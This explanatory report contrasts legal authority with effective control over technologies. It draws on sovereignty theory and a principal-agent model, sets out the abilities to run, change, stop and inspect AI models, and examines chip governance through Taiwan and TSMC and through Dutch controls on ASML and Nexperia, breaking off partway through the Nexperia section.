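# Legal authority and effective control: who can govern advanced technologies and frontier AI

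## What legal recognition and effective control mean

The right to govern a technology and the practical ability to do so often belong to different parties. A government can order a company to withdraw an AI model, but the company's engineers are the ones who can switch it off. Legal authority is a right, recognised by law or by other states, to make binding decisions about something. Effective control is the practical ability to run, change, stop or inspect a technology, or to make the people who can do so obey.

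The last part of that definition matters because governments seldom operate the technologies they regulate. If a company can safely ignore a government's orders, the government has legal authority but not effective control. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Fried, *Who Governs the Machine*, 2026). The government did not run the servers, but it could make Anthropic act, and to that extent it had effective control over whether the models ran.

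Effective control of a technology does not create a right to govern it. Writing about AI companies in a May 2026 encyclical, which Fried quotes, Pope Leo XIV rejected the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

Lawyers use "effective control" more narrowly. In *International humanitarian law and policy on Occupation*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that a state occupies a territory when it has effective control there without consent or sovereign title. In a 1986 judgment that the ICRC reproduces, the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be legally responsible for abuses by the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, only if it had effective control of the operations in question.

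### Statehood in law and in fact

The distinction between authority and control comes from the study of states, where the two can differ widely. In *Why Africa's Weak States Persist*, Jackson and Rosberg (1982) tried to explain why the forty-odd states of sub-Saharan Africa had survived despite being among the weakest in the world. Between 1958 and the summer of 1981 there had been more than 41 successful coups in 22 of them, and the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had each at some time lost control of important parts of their territory. Yet none of the region's states had disappeared, broken up or lost land to a neighbour by force.

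Most political scientists used a definition of the state that came from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it as an organisation with compulsory jurisdiction over a territory and its people, which claims a monopoly of force there. Under this definition, rebels who hold a monopoly of force in an area have acquired the essential feature of a state. If several groups fight and none of them wins, there is no state. By this test Biafra, which broke away from Nigeria in 1967, and Katanga, which broke away from the Congo in 1960, had a good claim to be states while they lasted, and in 1981 Angola, Chad, Ethiopia and Uganda did not. Yet other governments, with few exceptions, refused to recognise Biafra and Katanga and continued to recognise the other four.

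International lawyers worked from a different definition. Ian Brownlie, a British legal scholar, followed the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States and listed four attributes: a defined territory, a permanent population, an effective government, and independence, meaning the right to enter into relations with other states. Jackson and Rosberg split this list in two. Population and government are matters of fact that have to be checked, and they make up empirical statehood. Jackson and Rosberg defined an effective government as one that can issue laws and commands, carry them out and enforce them across its territory. Territory and independence are legal conditions that only other states can grant, and they make up juridical statehood.

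The argument is that the empirical attributes could hardly explain why every African state survived, because they varied enormously across the continent. Kenya's government was much more effective than Uganda's, and Uganda's was much more effective in some years than in others. Recognition by other states, in contrast, had held constant throughout.

That reasoning needs a comparison with places that lacked recognition, and Jackson and Rosberg provide one. The Transkei was one of the black "homelands" that South Africa declared independent under apartheid, and South Africa reabsorbed it in 1994, when apartheid ended. Lesotho, a former British territory, lies wholly inside South Africa's borders. Jackson and Rosberg judged the Transkei to be as much an empirical state as some other territories in Africa. But only South Africa recognised it, so it had none of the rights of a state, while Lesotho,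 whose independence from Britain other governments had approved, had all of them. The comparison is imperfect because other governments had strong reasons to shun anything that apartheid had produced, but those reasons had nothing to do with how well the Transkei governed itself.

Other states kept recognising governments that could not govern, partly for ideological reasons. African nationalists had won independence colony by colony, and they came to identify it with the colonial borders, however arbitrary. Fear was another reason. Nearly every new government was vulnerable to secession or subversion, so each had reason to respect its neighbours' borders in the hope that they would respect its own, and in 1963 they wrote this bargain into the charter of the Organisation of African Unity. Membership of the United Nations and similar bodies also gave the new states a claim to be left alone.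 Outside powers, for their part, mostly intervened only where a recognised government had invited them. When Somalia seized Ethiopian land in 1977, the Soviet Union moved its military support from Somalia to Ethiopia.

In Zaire, legal recognition helped a government survive when it could not defend its own territory. Rebels based in Angola invaded the copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and again in 1978, and President Mobutu's army could not stop them. He called on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States, and they saved his regime. As the head of a recognised government, he could openly ask for the foreign troops he needed. The same recognition also helped to keep a corrupt government in office. Jackson and Rosberg conclude that other states, by protecting governments without being able to direct them, were partly responsible for keeping them weak.

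Their thesis has held up fairly well. Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993 and South Sudan left Sudan in 2011, but both had the consent of the government they were leaving. The thesis explains why a weak state survives and keeps its right to make law, but it gives no reason to think that such a state can enforce a law against a mining company, or against a technology firm with its servers abroad.

### Krasner's meanings of sovereignty

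"Juridical" and "empirical" statehood are Jackson and Rosberg's terms, though writers often credit them to the American political scientist Stephen Krasner. In *Sovereignty*, Krasner (1999) distinguished four ways people had used the word "sovereignty".

| Meaning | What the state has | Authority or control |
|---|---|---|
| International legal sovereignty | Recognition by other states as a juridically independent territory | Authority |
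| Westphalian sovereignty | The exclusion of outside powers from its own decision-making | Authority |
| Domestic sovereignty | An organised public authority, and effective control over what happens inside its borders | Both |
| Interdependence sovereignty | The ability to regulate the goods, people, capital, pollutants and ideas that cross its borders | Control |

Authority in this scheme means a right that the parties mutually recognise, while control can rest on force alone. Scholars disagree about some of the classifications in the right-hand column. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, describes Westphalian sovereignty as only "partly" a matter of authority, whereas Krasner treats it as wholly one. The lawyer Jack Goldsmith, in a review also called *Sovereignty*, classifies domestic sovereignty as control. Keohane's "partly" seems to describe practice better, because a state may have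 every right to keep foreigners out of its decisions and still be unable to do so.

Five years later, Krasner (2004), in *The Hole in the Whole*, reduced the list to international legal, Westphalian and domestic sovereignty. Under the first, states should recognise juridically independent territories. Under the second, they should not intervene in one another's internal affairs, a rule Krasner would rather have named after Emmerich de Vattel, the Swiss jurist who first spelled it out a century after the Peace of Westphalia. Domestic sovereignty has no such rule, since it describes how a country's institutions are arranged and how well they work. By *Recognition: Organized Hypocrisy Once Again* (2013), Krasner was counting the regulation of cross-border activities, which had belonged to interdependence sovereignty, as part of domestic sovereignty.

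Krasner argues that a state can have any of these without the others, and he gives examples of most of the combinations. Failed states are recognised although their governments control little. The People's Republic of China governed itself effectively from the 1950s to the 1970s while many states refused to recognise it. When those states did recognise it, they withdrew recognition from Taiwan, which continued to govern itself just as effectively. Ukraine and Byelorussia were internationally recognised from 1945 until the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow made their decisions. The members of the European Union voluntarily gave up part of their independence by accepting majority votes and the rulings of a common court, and nobody doubts that they are states. Somaliland, which no other state recognised when Krasner wrote in 2013, ran an HIV programme with foreign support when the rest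 of Somalia had none. He estimated in that essay that between a quarter and a third of generally recognised states lacked effective domestic or Westphalian sovereignty.

Jackson and Rosberg's pair of terms fits Ukraine and Byelorussia worst. Both had recognition and a working administration that could enforce decisions over the population, but they lacked the power to make those decisions for themselves. The Westphalian meaning is worth keeping separate because a country can be well governed and have a seat at the United Nations while somebody outside it decides what its government does. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies all four meanings to what states and technology companies now say about AI.

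Krasner agrees with Jackson and Rosberg on most of the facts but disagrees about what sustains the system. He calls it "organised hypocrisy", in which governments maintain the rules of sovereignty because the rules are useful to them, but break them when they have both a motive and the power. In *The Hole in the Whole* he cites a count of 198 forcible interventions between 1555 and 2000 in which one state tried to change another's domestic regime. There is no authority above states to prevent this. He argues that even the recognition of weak former colonies was convenient for the Europeans, who no longer wanted to rule these places directly but still had interests there and needed a government with which to sign agreements.

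The two accounts are closer than they look, because Jackson and Rosberg's explanation relies heavily on mutual fear, which is also a kind of self-interest. The key question is what happens when a powerful state no longer finds the rule useful. Two decades of stable African borders are not enough evidence to answer it, because outside powers seldom wanted to redraw a border in those years. The same uncertainty applies to any legal authority that depends on stronger parties choosing to respect it.

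### Formal and real authority

In other organisations, as in states, the person with the right to decide may not be the one who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this split inside a hierarchy. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the model, whoever has the information holds real authority. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she usually won't if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

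The model has a principal (she) and an agent (he), who between them will carry out one project or none. Several projects are available and they all look alike beforehand. For each party at least one of them would be very bad, so nobody picks blindly. Each can investigate at a cost. With probability E the principal learns everything about all the projects, and otherwise she learns nothing; the agent's probability is e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth b to him. If his favourite goes ahead she can expect αB, and if hers goes ahead he can expect βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. When the principal has formal authority, their payoffs are:

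uₚ = EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

uₐ = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

With probability E, the principal is informed and chooses her preferred option. With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent is informed, so he recommends his preferred option and she approves it. The final terms are what each gives up to become informed.

Suppose the principal is informed with probability 0.2 and the agent with probability 0.8. The principal decides in 20% of cases. In 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), only the agent is informed, so he in effect decides, although he has no right to. In the remaining 16% (0.8 × 0.2), neither is informed and nothing goes ahead. If α is 0.5, the principal's payoff before costs is 0.2B + 0.64 × 0.5B = 0.52B.

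Suppose the principal becomes better informed, so that E rises to 0.5. If the agent works as hard as before, the principal decides in 50% of cases, the agent decides in 40%, and the share in which neither is informed falls to 10%. The principal's payoff before costs rises to 0.70B.

But the agent has less reason to work as hard as before. His effort earns him his favourite project only when she is uninformed, because otherwise she does as she likes. He will therefore put in effort up to the point where

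(1 − E)b = g′ₐ(e),

that is, where the gain from a little more effort equals its extra cost. When E goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the left-hand side drops from 0.8b to 0.5b. Aghion and Tirole leave the shape of the cost curve open. With a simple one, gₐ(e) = ½be², the agent's best choice is e = 1 − E, which gives the original 0.8 and then a fall to 0.5. The principal now decides in 50% of cases, the agent in 25%, and nobody in 25%. Her payoff is 0.625B, which is still better than 0.52B. If the two had agreed more closely to begin with, she would have done worse. At α = 0.9 her payoff before costs falls from 0.776B to 0.725B, because she has discouraged an agent whose choices suited her nearly as well as her own.

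An agent may also withhold information he has at the start that would make the principal's own investigation easier. If he shares it, she will be informed more often, so he will get βb more often and his own favourite less often. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains by sharing only if β is greater than e, so with e at 0.8 and β at 0.5, he stays silent.

Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. Closer checking makes the agent behave better in those cases, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the model that regulators should know less. A government that oversees an AI company is probably in both positions. More inspection should help when it checks the company against a known rule. But when it depends on the company to look for dangers that nobody has yet described,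 a company that expects to be overruled may look less hard or report less of what it finds.

In the model, a person with formal authority also loses real authority when she oversees too many agents, when the decision is urgent, or when several superiors share the oversight and must all agree before they intervene. All three conditions are familiar in government, and Aghion and Tirole mention oversight by several ministries.

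The model overstates the principal's power in one respect, because she gets her way once she is informed. It leaves out cases such as a ministry that knows exactly what it wants a company abroad to change in a piece of software but has no way to access the software. Effective control of a technology requires information, together with either physical or technical access or power over someone who has that access.

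### What it takes to control an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer feeds a program huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its output is good. These numbers, called weights, are the finished product and are stored in files that somebody can copy. Most leading American companies keep their weights on servers that they or a partner control, and customers send requests to those servers over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files for anyone to download.

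Weights are useless without compute, the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats compute as one of four pillars of a country's "sovereign AI", alongside data, models and norms, and describes sovereignty over them as ranging from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Control of a single model also comes in degrees, and it helps to divide that control into four abilities.

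Running a model takes both its weights and enough compute. A company that has the weights but no data centre must rent one. A country without weights of its own can run only the models that others release or license to it, even if it has data centres. Paying customers rely on the company to run the model, and can use it only as long as the company keeps answering their requests.

Changing a model usually means training it further, which alters the weights. The developer can also leave the weights alone and change what surrounds them, such as the model's standing instructions or the filters that block certain requests. Customers can make some changes too, within limits the developer sets.

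More actors can stop a model than can build or run one. The developer can close the service, the owner of the data centre can cut off the machines, and a government with power over either of them can order them to do so. None of this takes much understanding of how the model works, which is one reason a government that could never build or run a frontier model may still be able to shut one down. An open-weight model is much harder to stop, because strangers may have copies that nobody can trace.

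Inspection ranges from sending test questions through the public service, which anyone with an account can do, to studying the weights, the training records and the company's internal versions of the model. An outsider can study these only with the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, inspection is how a principal raises E. A government that can't inspect a model has to approve or forbid it largely on the developer's word.

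The same four abilities apply, with small adjustments, to a chip factory, a cloud service or a network of satellites, and different parties may have each of them. For any such technology, then, there are four things to find out:

- Who had the legal authority, and which law, or which other states' recognition, did it rest on?
- Who could run, change, stop or inspect the technology?
- Could the party with the legal authority make the others obey, and by what means?
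- When they disagreed, what happened?

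## Taiwan: control of chip production without diplomatic recognition

Taiwan is close to the opposite of the weak African states that Jackson and Rosberg studied. Its government enforces its own laws over some 23 million people and has its own army, courts and currency, but very few governments recognise it as a state. Taiwan is also home to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the chips that frontier AI models run on.

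### Taiwan's legal position

The government in Taipei, which still calls its state the Republic of China, held China's seat at the United Nations from 1945 and kept it after losing the mainland to the Communists in 1949. In October 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which gave the seat to the People's Republic and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, then Taiwan's leader. The resolution deals only with who represents China. It does not mention Taiwan or settle who has sovereignty over the island. Beijing nevertheless treats it as confirming that Taiwan is part of China and uses it to keep Taiwan out of UN bodies. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak 2026) reports that the Marshall Islands objected to this use of the resolution at the General Assembly in September 2026.

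The United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. By October 2026 only 12 governments kept formal relations with Taiwan, seven of them in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026). Taiwan has no seat at the UN or in its agencies. It attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its relations with Beijing were warmer, and has not attended since.

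Other governments work with Taiwan without committing to a position on its status. In September 2026, Taiwan launched an intergovernmental body, the World Alliance for Disaster Management. As Huljak describes, the founding members were Taiwan, 11 of the governments that recognise it, and Somaliland. Agencies from countries that do not recognise Taiwan joined as observers or partners.

In Krasner's scheme, Taiwan lacks international legal sovereignty, but he wrote in 2004 that it had effective domestic and Westphalian sovereignty, meaning that its institutions worked and outsiders did not make its decisions. He still looks right about the institutions. He is also right about outsiders in Beijing's case, since the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, but less so in Washington's, since the US government has decided since 2020 whether a factory in Taiwan may sell chips to certain Chinese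 companies.

### TSMC's share of the market

TSMC is a contract manufacturer. Companies such as Apple and Nvidia design chips, and TSMC makes them in factories called fabs. Each generation of its manufacturing process has a name such as 3 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same space.

The usual estimate is that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, although the figure depends on how "advanced" is defined. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, was about 70% by revenue in 2025. Its share is highest in AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all send their main designs to TSMC, so outside China it makes nearly all AI accelerators. It also does much of the advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and fast memory into one accelerator.

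These figures are for TSMC as a whole, and Taiwan's share of production is slightly lower because TSMC now has fabs abroad. To run its fabs, TSMC needs machines from the United States, Japan and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The Taiwanese government owns only about 6% of TSMC, and its power over the company comes mostly from the law.

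### What Taiwan's government can stop

Taiwan's export controls work without diplomatic recognition because the companies that must obey them are in Taiwan. These companies need permits to sell anything to the people and organisations on a government list. In June 2025 the trade administration added 601 names, bringing the total to 10,844, as reported in WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The additions included Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and designs its own AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The list already included the Taliban and al-Qaeda, according to AP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025).

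According to WorldECR, the administration said its updates mainly follow the lists of friendly countries and the UN Security Council. Taiwan therefore enforces Security Council decisions even though it cannot sit on the council. The United States had already cut Huawei off from TSMC's best chips five years before the 2025 listing, so the listing mattered more to smaller Taiwanese suppliers that American rules did not cover.

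Taiwan has also tried to use chips as diplomatic pressure. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital. In September 2025 Taiwan announced that 47 products, including chips, would need permits for export to South Africa. It suspended the measure two days later to allow talks, too soon to show whether the pressure would have worked. South Africa is also a small customer. Restricting chip exports to a large economy would be much harder, because most of the chips TSMC makes are American companies' products.

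The government can also restrict where TSMC makes its newest chips, and its policy has changed more than once. In November 2024, Taiwanese law required chipmakers to keep their foreign factories at least one generation behind their factories at home (Taipei Times, 2024). The economics minister, J.W. Kuo, then said that TSMC could decide whether to make 2 nm chips in the United States. Bamboo Works' *Taiwan lifts advanced chip manufacturing export restrictions for U.S* treated this as the end of the policy.

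In 2025, however, the legislature strengthened the law. Heise's *TSMC not allowed to produce chips with cutting-edge tech in the US* reports that officials can now attach conditions to investments abroad. It also reports that Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed TSMC was the main target and said he wanted an "N minus 1" rule, which would keep the newest generation in Taiwan. Officials can also reject or cancel investments that endanger national security or damage the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*. Another official has described a stricter "N-2" rule, under which foreign fabs would stay two generations behind (PC Gamer's *Taiwan plans to keep cutting-edge nodes close to home*). The government has clear legal authority over these investments, but it has been much less clear about how it intends to use that authority.

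### How an American rule stopped a Taiwanese factory

American export controls originally covered goods leaving the United States and foreign goods with American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology, even if those goods contain nothing American and were never in the United States.

The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, which meant companies needed a licence to send Huawei anything covered by American export regulations. The regulations generally covered a foreign product only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value. TSMC's chips were below that threshold, so TSMC kept supplying Huawei, then one of its two largest customers.

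On 15 May 2020 the department changed the test from what was in a chip to what had made it. A chip from Taiwan now needed an American licence if three conditions held:

1. Huawei or one of its listed affiliates had designed the chip.
2. The fab, or a major piece of equipment in it, was itself the direct product of certain American technology or software.
3. The seller knew that the chip was going to Huawei.

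TSMC's Huawei business met all three conditions. Huawei designed its own phone and AI chips, and every advanced fab needed American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The department allowed 120 days for chips already in production. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May and stopped shipping to it by 14 September. In August the department dropped the first condition to stop Huawei from avoiding the rule by buying chips that others had designed.

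No American official worked in TSMC's fabs or had authority under Taiwanese law to give it orders. But if TSMC broke the rule, it risked fines and, much worse, losing the American machines, spare parts and software that kept its production lines going. Most of its customers were also American. Taiwan's government went along with the rule, and even if it had wanted the sales to continue, it could not have replaced what TSMC stood to lose. Lawyers dispute whether the United States has any right to regulate a sale between a Taiwanese company and a Chinese one, but this legal question did not affect TSMC's decision.

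The rule was less successful at permanently keeping TSMC's chips from Huawei, because TSMC does not always know who will end up with its chips. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. Huawei had also turned to SMIC, which by 2023 was making a 7 nm phone chip for it.

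### The 2026 trade terms and the move to Arizona

Washington has since used tariffs to bring the factories themselves to the United States. In January 2026 the two sides signed a deal under which Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in American production, and Taiwan is to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* gives the terms for future chip tariffs under Section 232, a law that allows duties on national-security grounds. While a Taiwanese company is building new capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of these duties, and 1.5 times once the project is complete. A company that builds a fab for 20,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a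 month could thus import 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards, which gives it a reason to keep building. Focus Taiwan reported at the time that the deal set no deadline for the companies' investment.

Taiwan and the United States signed a fuller trade agreement in February, but in the same month the US Supreme Court struck down the general tariffs that the agreement was meant to limit. The US government then began rebuilding those tariffs under another law. On 25 November it proposed new duties on 14 economies, capped at 15% for Taiwan, to take effect only after a public hearing on 25 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). These duties would mostly affect Taiwan's traditional industries and farms. Chips, computers and related goods, which make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, come under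 Section 232. As of late November, the US government had not announced its Section 232 tariff on chips, according to a statement by Taiwan's Cabinet carried in 台灣好新聞's *美公布結構性產能過剩301條款調查結果* (2026).

So Taiwan made its promises to avoid a tariff that did not yet exist. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion, for a total of 12 facilities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the increase as a result of the January deal. In the same document, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, attributes it to strong demand from American customers. Both could be true, but the announcement alone is weak evidence that the tariff threat caused the increase.

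Much less production has moved than the investment figures suggest. Only the first Arizona fab is making chips. It has used a 4 nm process since late 2024, and the share of usable chips it turns out is comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. The rest of the schedule is in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026):

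| Arizona fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16, the generation after it | By the end of the decade |
| Fifth (begun 4 December 2026) | Not announced | No date |

Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that in July TSMC was preparing the site for its fourth fab there. TSMC only began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, so AI accelerator chips made in Arizona may still have to cross the Pacific for packaging before anyone can use them. In 2025, Wei expected Arizona to eventually have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond.

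This schedule has not yet forced Taiwan to enforce its limits on foreign production. The Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips while the fabs in Taiwan make 2 nm ones, which satisfies even the N-2 rule. That could change with the third Arizona fab. TSMC plans to introduce A14, the generation after A16, in 2028. Under N-1 it could then make A16 chips in Arizona, but under N-2 it would have to wait another generation. If the United States pressed for A16 anyway, Taiwan would have to either set aside its own law or refuse its most important protector.

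### Do chips protect Taiwan in place of recognition?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The idea is that China will not attack because it would lose too much, and that other countries will defend Taiwan because they need its fabs.

There is a good case that Taiwan's chip industry protects it better than diplomatic recognition would. Recognition is poor protection against a determined neighbour, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed. An invader could make little use of the fabs, which depend on a steady supply of foreign parts, chemicals, software and expertise. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. The United States also has an interest in the fabs whatever it thinks of Taiwan's legal status, because its share of world chip fabrication fell from 37% in 1990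 to less than 10% in 2024, by the U.S. Department of Commerce's figures.

One argument against the idea that TSMC deters a Chinese invasion is that China refrained from invading for decades before the company existed. The difficulty of crossing the Taiwan Strait against the American navy explains that well enough. American export controls have also reduced what China would lose if the fabs were destroyed. Chinese companies can no longer buy TSMC's best AI chips, so destroying the fabs would now hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones. A Chinese government that put unification above prosperity might even see that as a reason to attack.

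Customers that depend on Taiwan also have a reason to end that dependence. The United States has paid and pressed TSMC to build elsewhere, and the July announcement added to fears in Taiwan that the island would lose its advantage in chipmaking. According to Focus Taiwan, a Cabinet spokesperson replied that TSMC also planned 13 new fabs in Taiwan, which would keep most of the company's capacity and its best technology there.

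Taiwan's chip production would probably make a war more damaging, but it is a poor substitute for recognition. It has not slowed the loss of recognition. In early 2016, 22 governments recognised Taiwan, and ten of them withdrew recognition while TSMC was becoming indispensable. Recognition also lets a government openly invite foreign troops, as Mobutu did in Zaire. If Taiwan invited American troops, Beijing would call it interference in China's internal affairs, and most governments have no official position that would let them dispute that.

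### What non-recognition has cost in technology negotiations

According to Krasner, recognition gives a state the right to enter into any agreement it chooses. The United States does not recognize Taiwan, so the January deal was signed by their de facto embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* refers to "the Taiwan side" and to benefits to "both territories".

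Taiwan's lack of diplomatic recognition does not appear to have raised its tariff rate. The 15% cap that the United States proposed for Taiwan in November matches the cap for Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the European Union. Taiwan did promise a lot in exchange, including purchases of about $85 billion of American energy, aircraft and equipment by 2029. It also promised $250 billion of investment, which is more relative to the size of its economy than South Korea's $350 billion or Japan's $550 billion. But much of that investment would come from companies that had their own reasons to build in the United States, and Taiwan's dependence on American weapons would have weakened its bargaining position even with diplomatic recognition.

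The disadvantage of lacking diplomatic recognition is easier to see in international rule-making. When the United States convened Pax Silica, a group of countries concerned with the AI supply chain, in December 2025, Japan and South Korea were full participants and Taiwan was a guest contributor. The European Union and Canada were also guests, so lack of recognition may not explain Taiwan's guest status. It clearly does explain why Taiwan cannot speak or vote in the UN's forums on AI, while states with no chip industry can.

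## The Netherlands: export licences for ASML and the seizure of Nexperia

The Netherlands has the diplomatic standing that Taiwan lacks, and nobody disputes its right to make law for companies on its territory. Two of those companies are important to the world's chip supply. ASML, in Veldhoven, makes the lithography machines that every advanced chipmaker, including TSMC, relies on. Nexperia, in Nijmegen, makes cheap, simple chips that go into almost every car.

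### Why chipmakers need ASML

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. A fab repeats this dozens of times to build up the layers of a chip. The smallest feature that the machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light (λ) and on its numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

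smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process, and engineers struggle to get it much below 0.3. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35, so with k₁ at 0.3 they print features about 43 nm across. Its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and have an NA of 0.33, which brings the figure down to about 12 nm. (The "2 nm" in the name of a process is a label and doesn't measure any feature.)

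EUV light is very hard to produce. The machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML spent about two decades on the technology, and no other company sells such a machine. That makes the supply of EUV machines a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Fabs also depend on ASML's engineers and spare parts after the sale. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable TSMC's machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan.

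ASML depends on suppliers too. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego.

A fab without EUV can make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times on a DUV machine, at a higher cost and with more defects. SMIC made its 7 nm phone chip for Huawei this way, which helps explain why American officials also sought to restrict DUV machines.

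### Who decides on an ASML licence

Under European Union law, companies need a licence to export goods on a common "dual-use" list, meaning civilian goods with military uses, outside the EU. Each member state decides on its own companies' applications, and can add goods to the list for its own exporters on grounds of public security. ASML applies to an office of Dutch customs, which acts for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Dutch government therefore has the legal authority to decide on the export of every ASML machine.

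In 2018 the Dutch government licensed the sale of one ASML EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but the machine fell short of the 25% threshold for American content, according to a January 2020 Reuters report. They then lobbied the Dutch government. The licence lapsed on 30 June 2019, and in July American officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. The Dutch government never renewed the licence.

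The US government then turned to DUV machines. In October 2022 it barred American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese fabs, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The following January the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed on wider controls but did not publish the agreement. From 1 September 2023 ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The minister's letter announcing the policy had not named China or ASML.

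The United States also wanted controls on two older models. In October 2023 it cut the 25% threshold to zero for these machines when bound for certain advanced Chinese fabs, so that a single American part brought them under American law. The rule exempted machines from a country that controlled them itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own list, so ASML could then apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

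The Netherlands had formally extended its authority, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, described the step as her own decision on security grounds. In practice, the United States had returned a decision it had taken over, presumably because it expected the Dutch to decide in much the same way. The same thing happened in December 2024. The United States extended the foreign direct product rule that had stopped TSMC's sales to Huawei to cover more chipmaking equipment, but it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls.

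Dutch ministers had some freedom over timing and scope. They took almost a year to cover the two older models, and they left enough DUV machines uncontrolled that China still provided 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. They also had their own reasons to be careful, since Dutch intelligence services had warned for years about Chinese theft of chip technology. But it is hard to see how they could have licensed an EUV machine for China against American wishes, because ASML could not build any EUV machines without the light source from San Diego.

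The Netherlands also has no say in what the United States allows once ASML has given up the sales. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China, although making that chip requires ASML's EUV machines. Tan (2026) warns in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* that allies will not comply indefinitely if Washington keeps changing the rules to suit itself.

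### The order against Nexperia

Nexperia came out of the chip business of the Dutch electronics company Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought it between 2018 and 2020, and its founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. Nexperia's transistors and logic chips control car systems such as headlights, airbags and brakes. They are simple, but carmakers cannot quickly swap them for parts they have not tested.

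Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and shipped them to Asia, where its other plants cut them into chips, then packaged and tested them. About 70% of its products were packaged in China, according to Bits&Chips' *Nexperia ramps assembly capacity outside China*. In Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the head of the Chinese unit said that a single plant in Dongguan accounted for about 70% of shipments.

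The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. The resulting restrictions did not at first apply to Nexperia because it was a separate Dutch company. At the end of September 2025, the US government adopted the Affiliates Rule, which applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed company.

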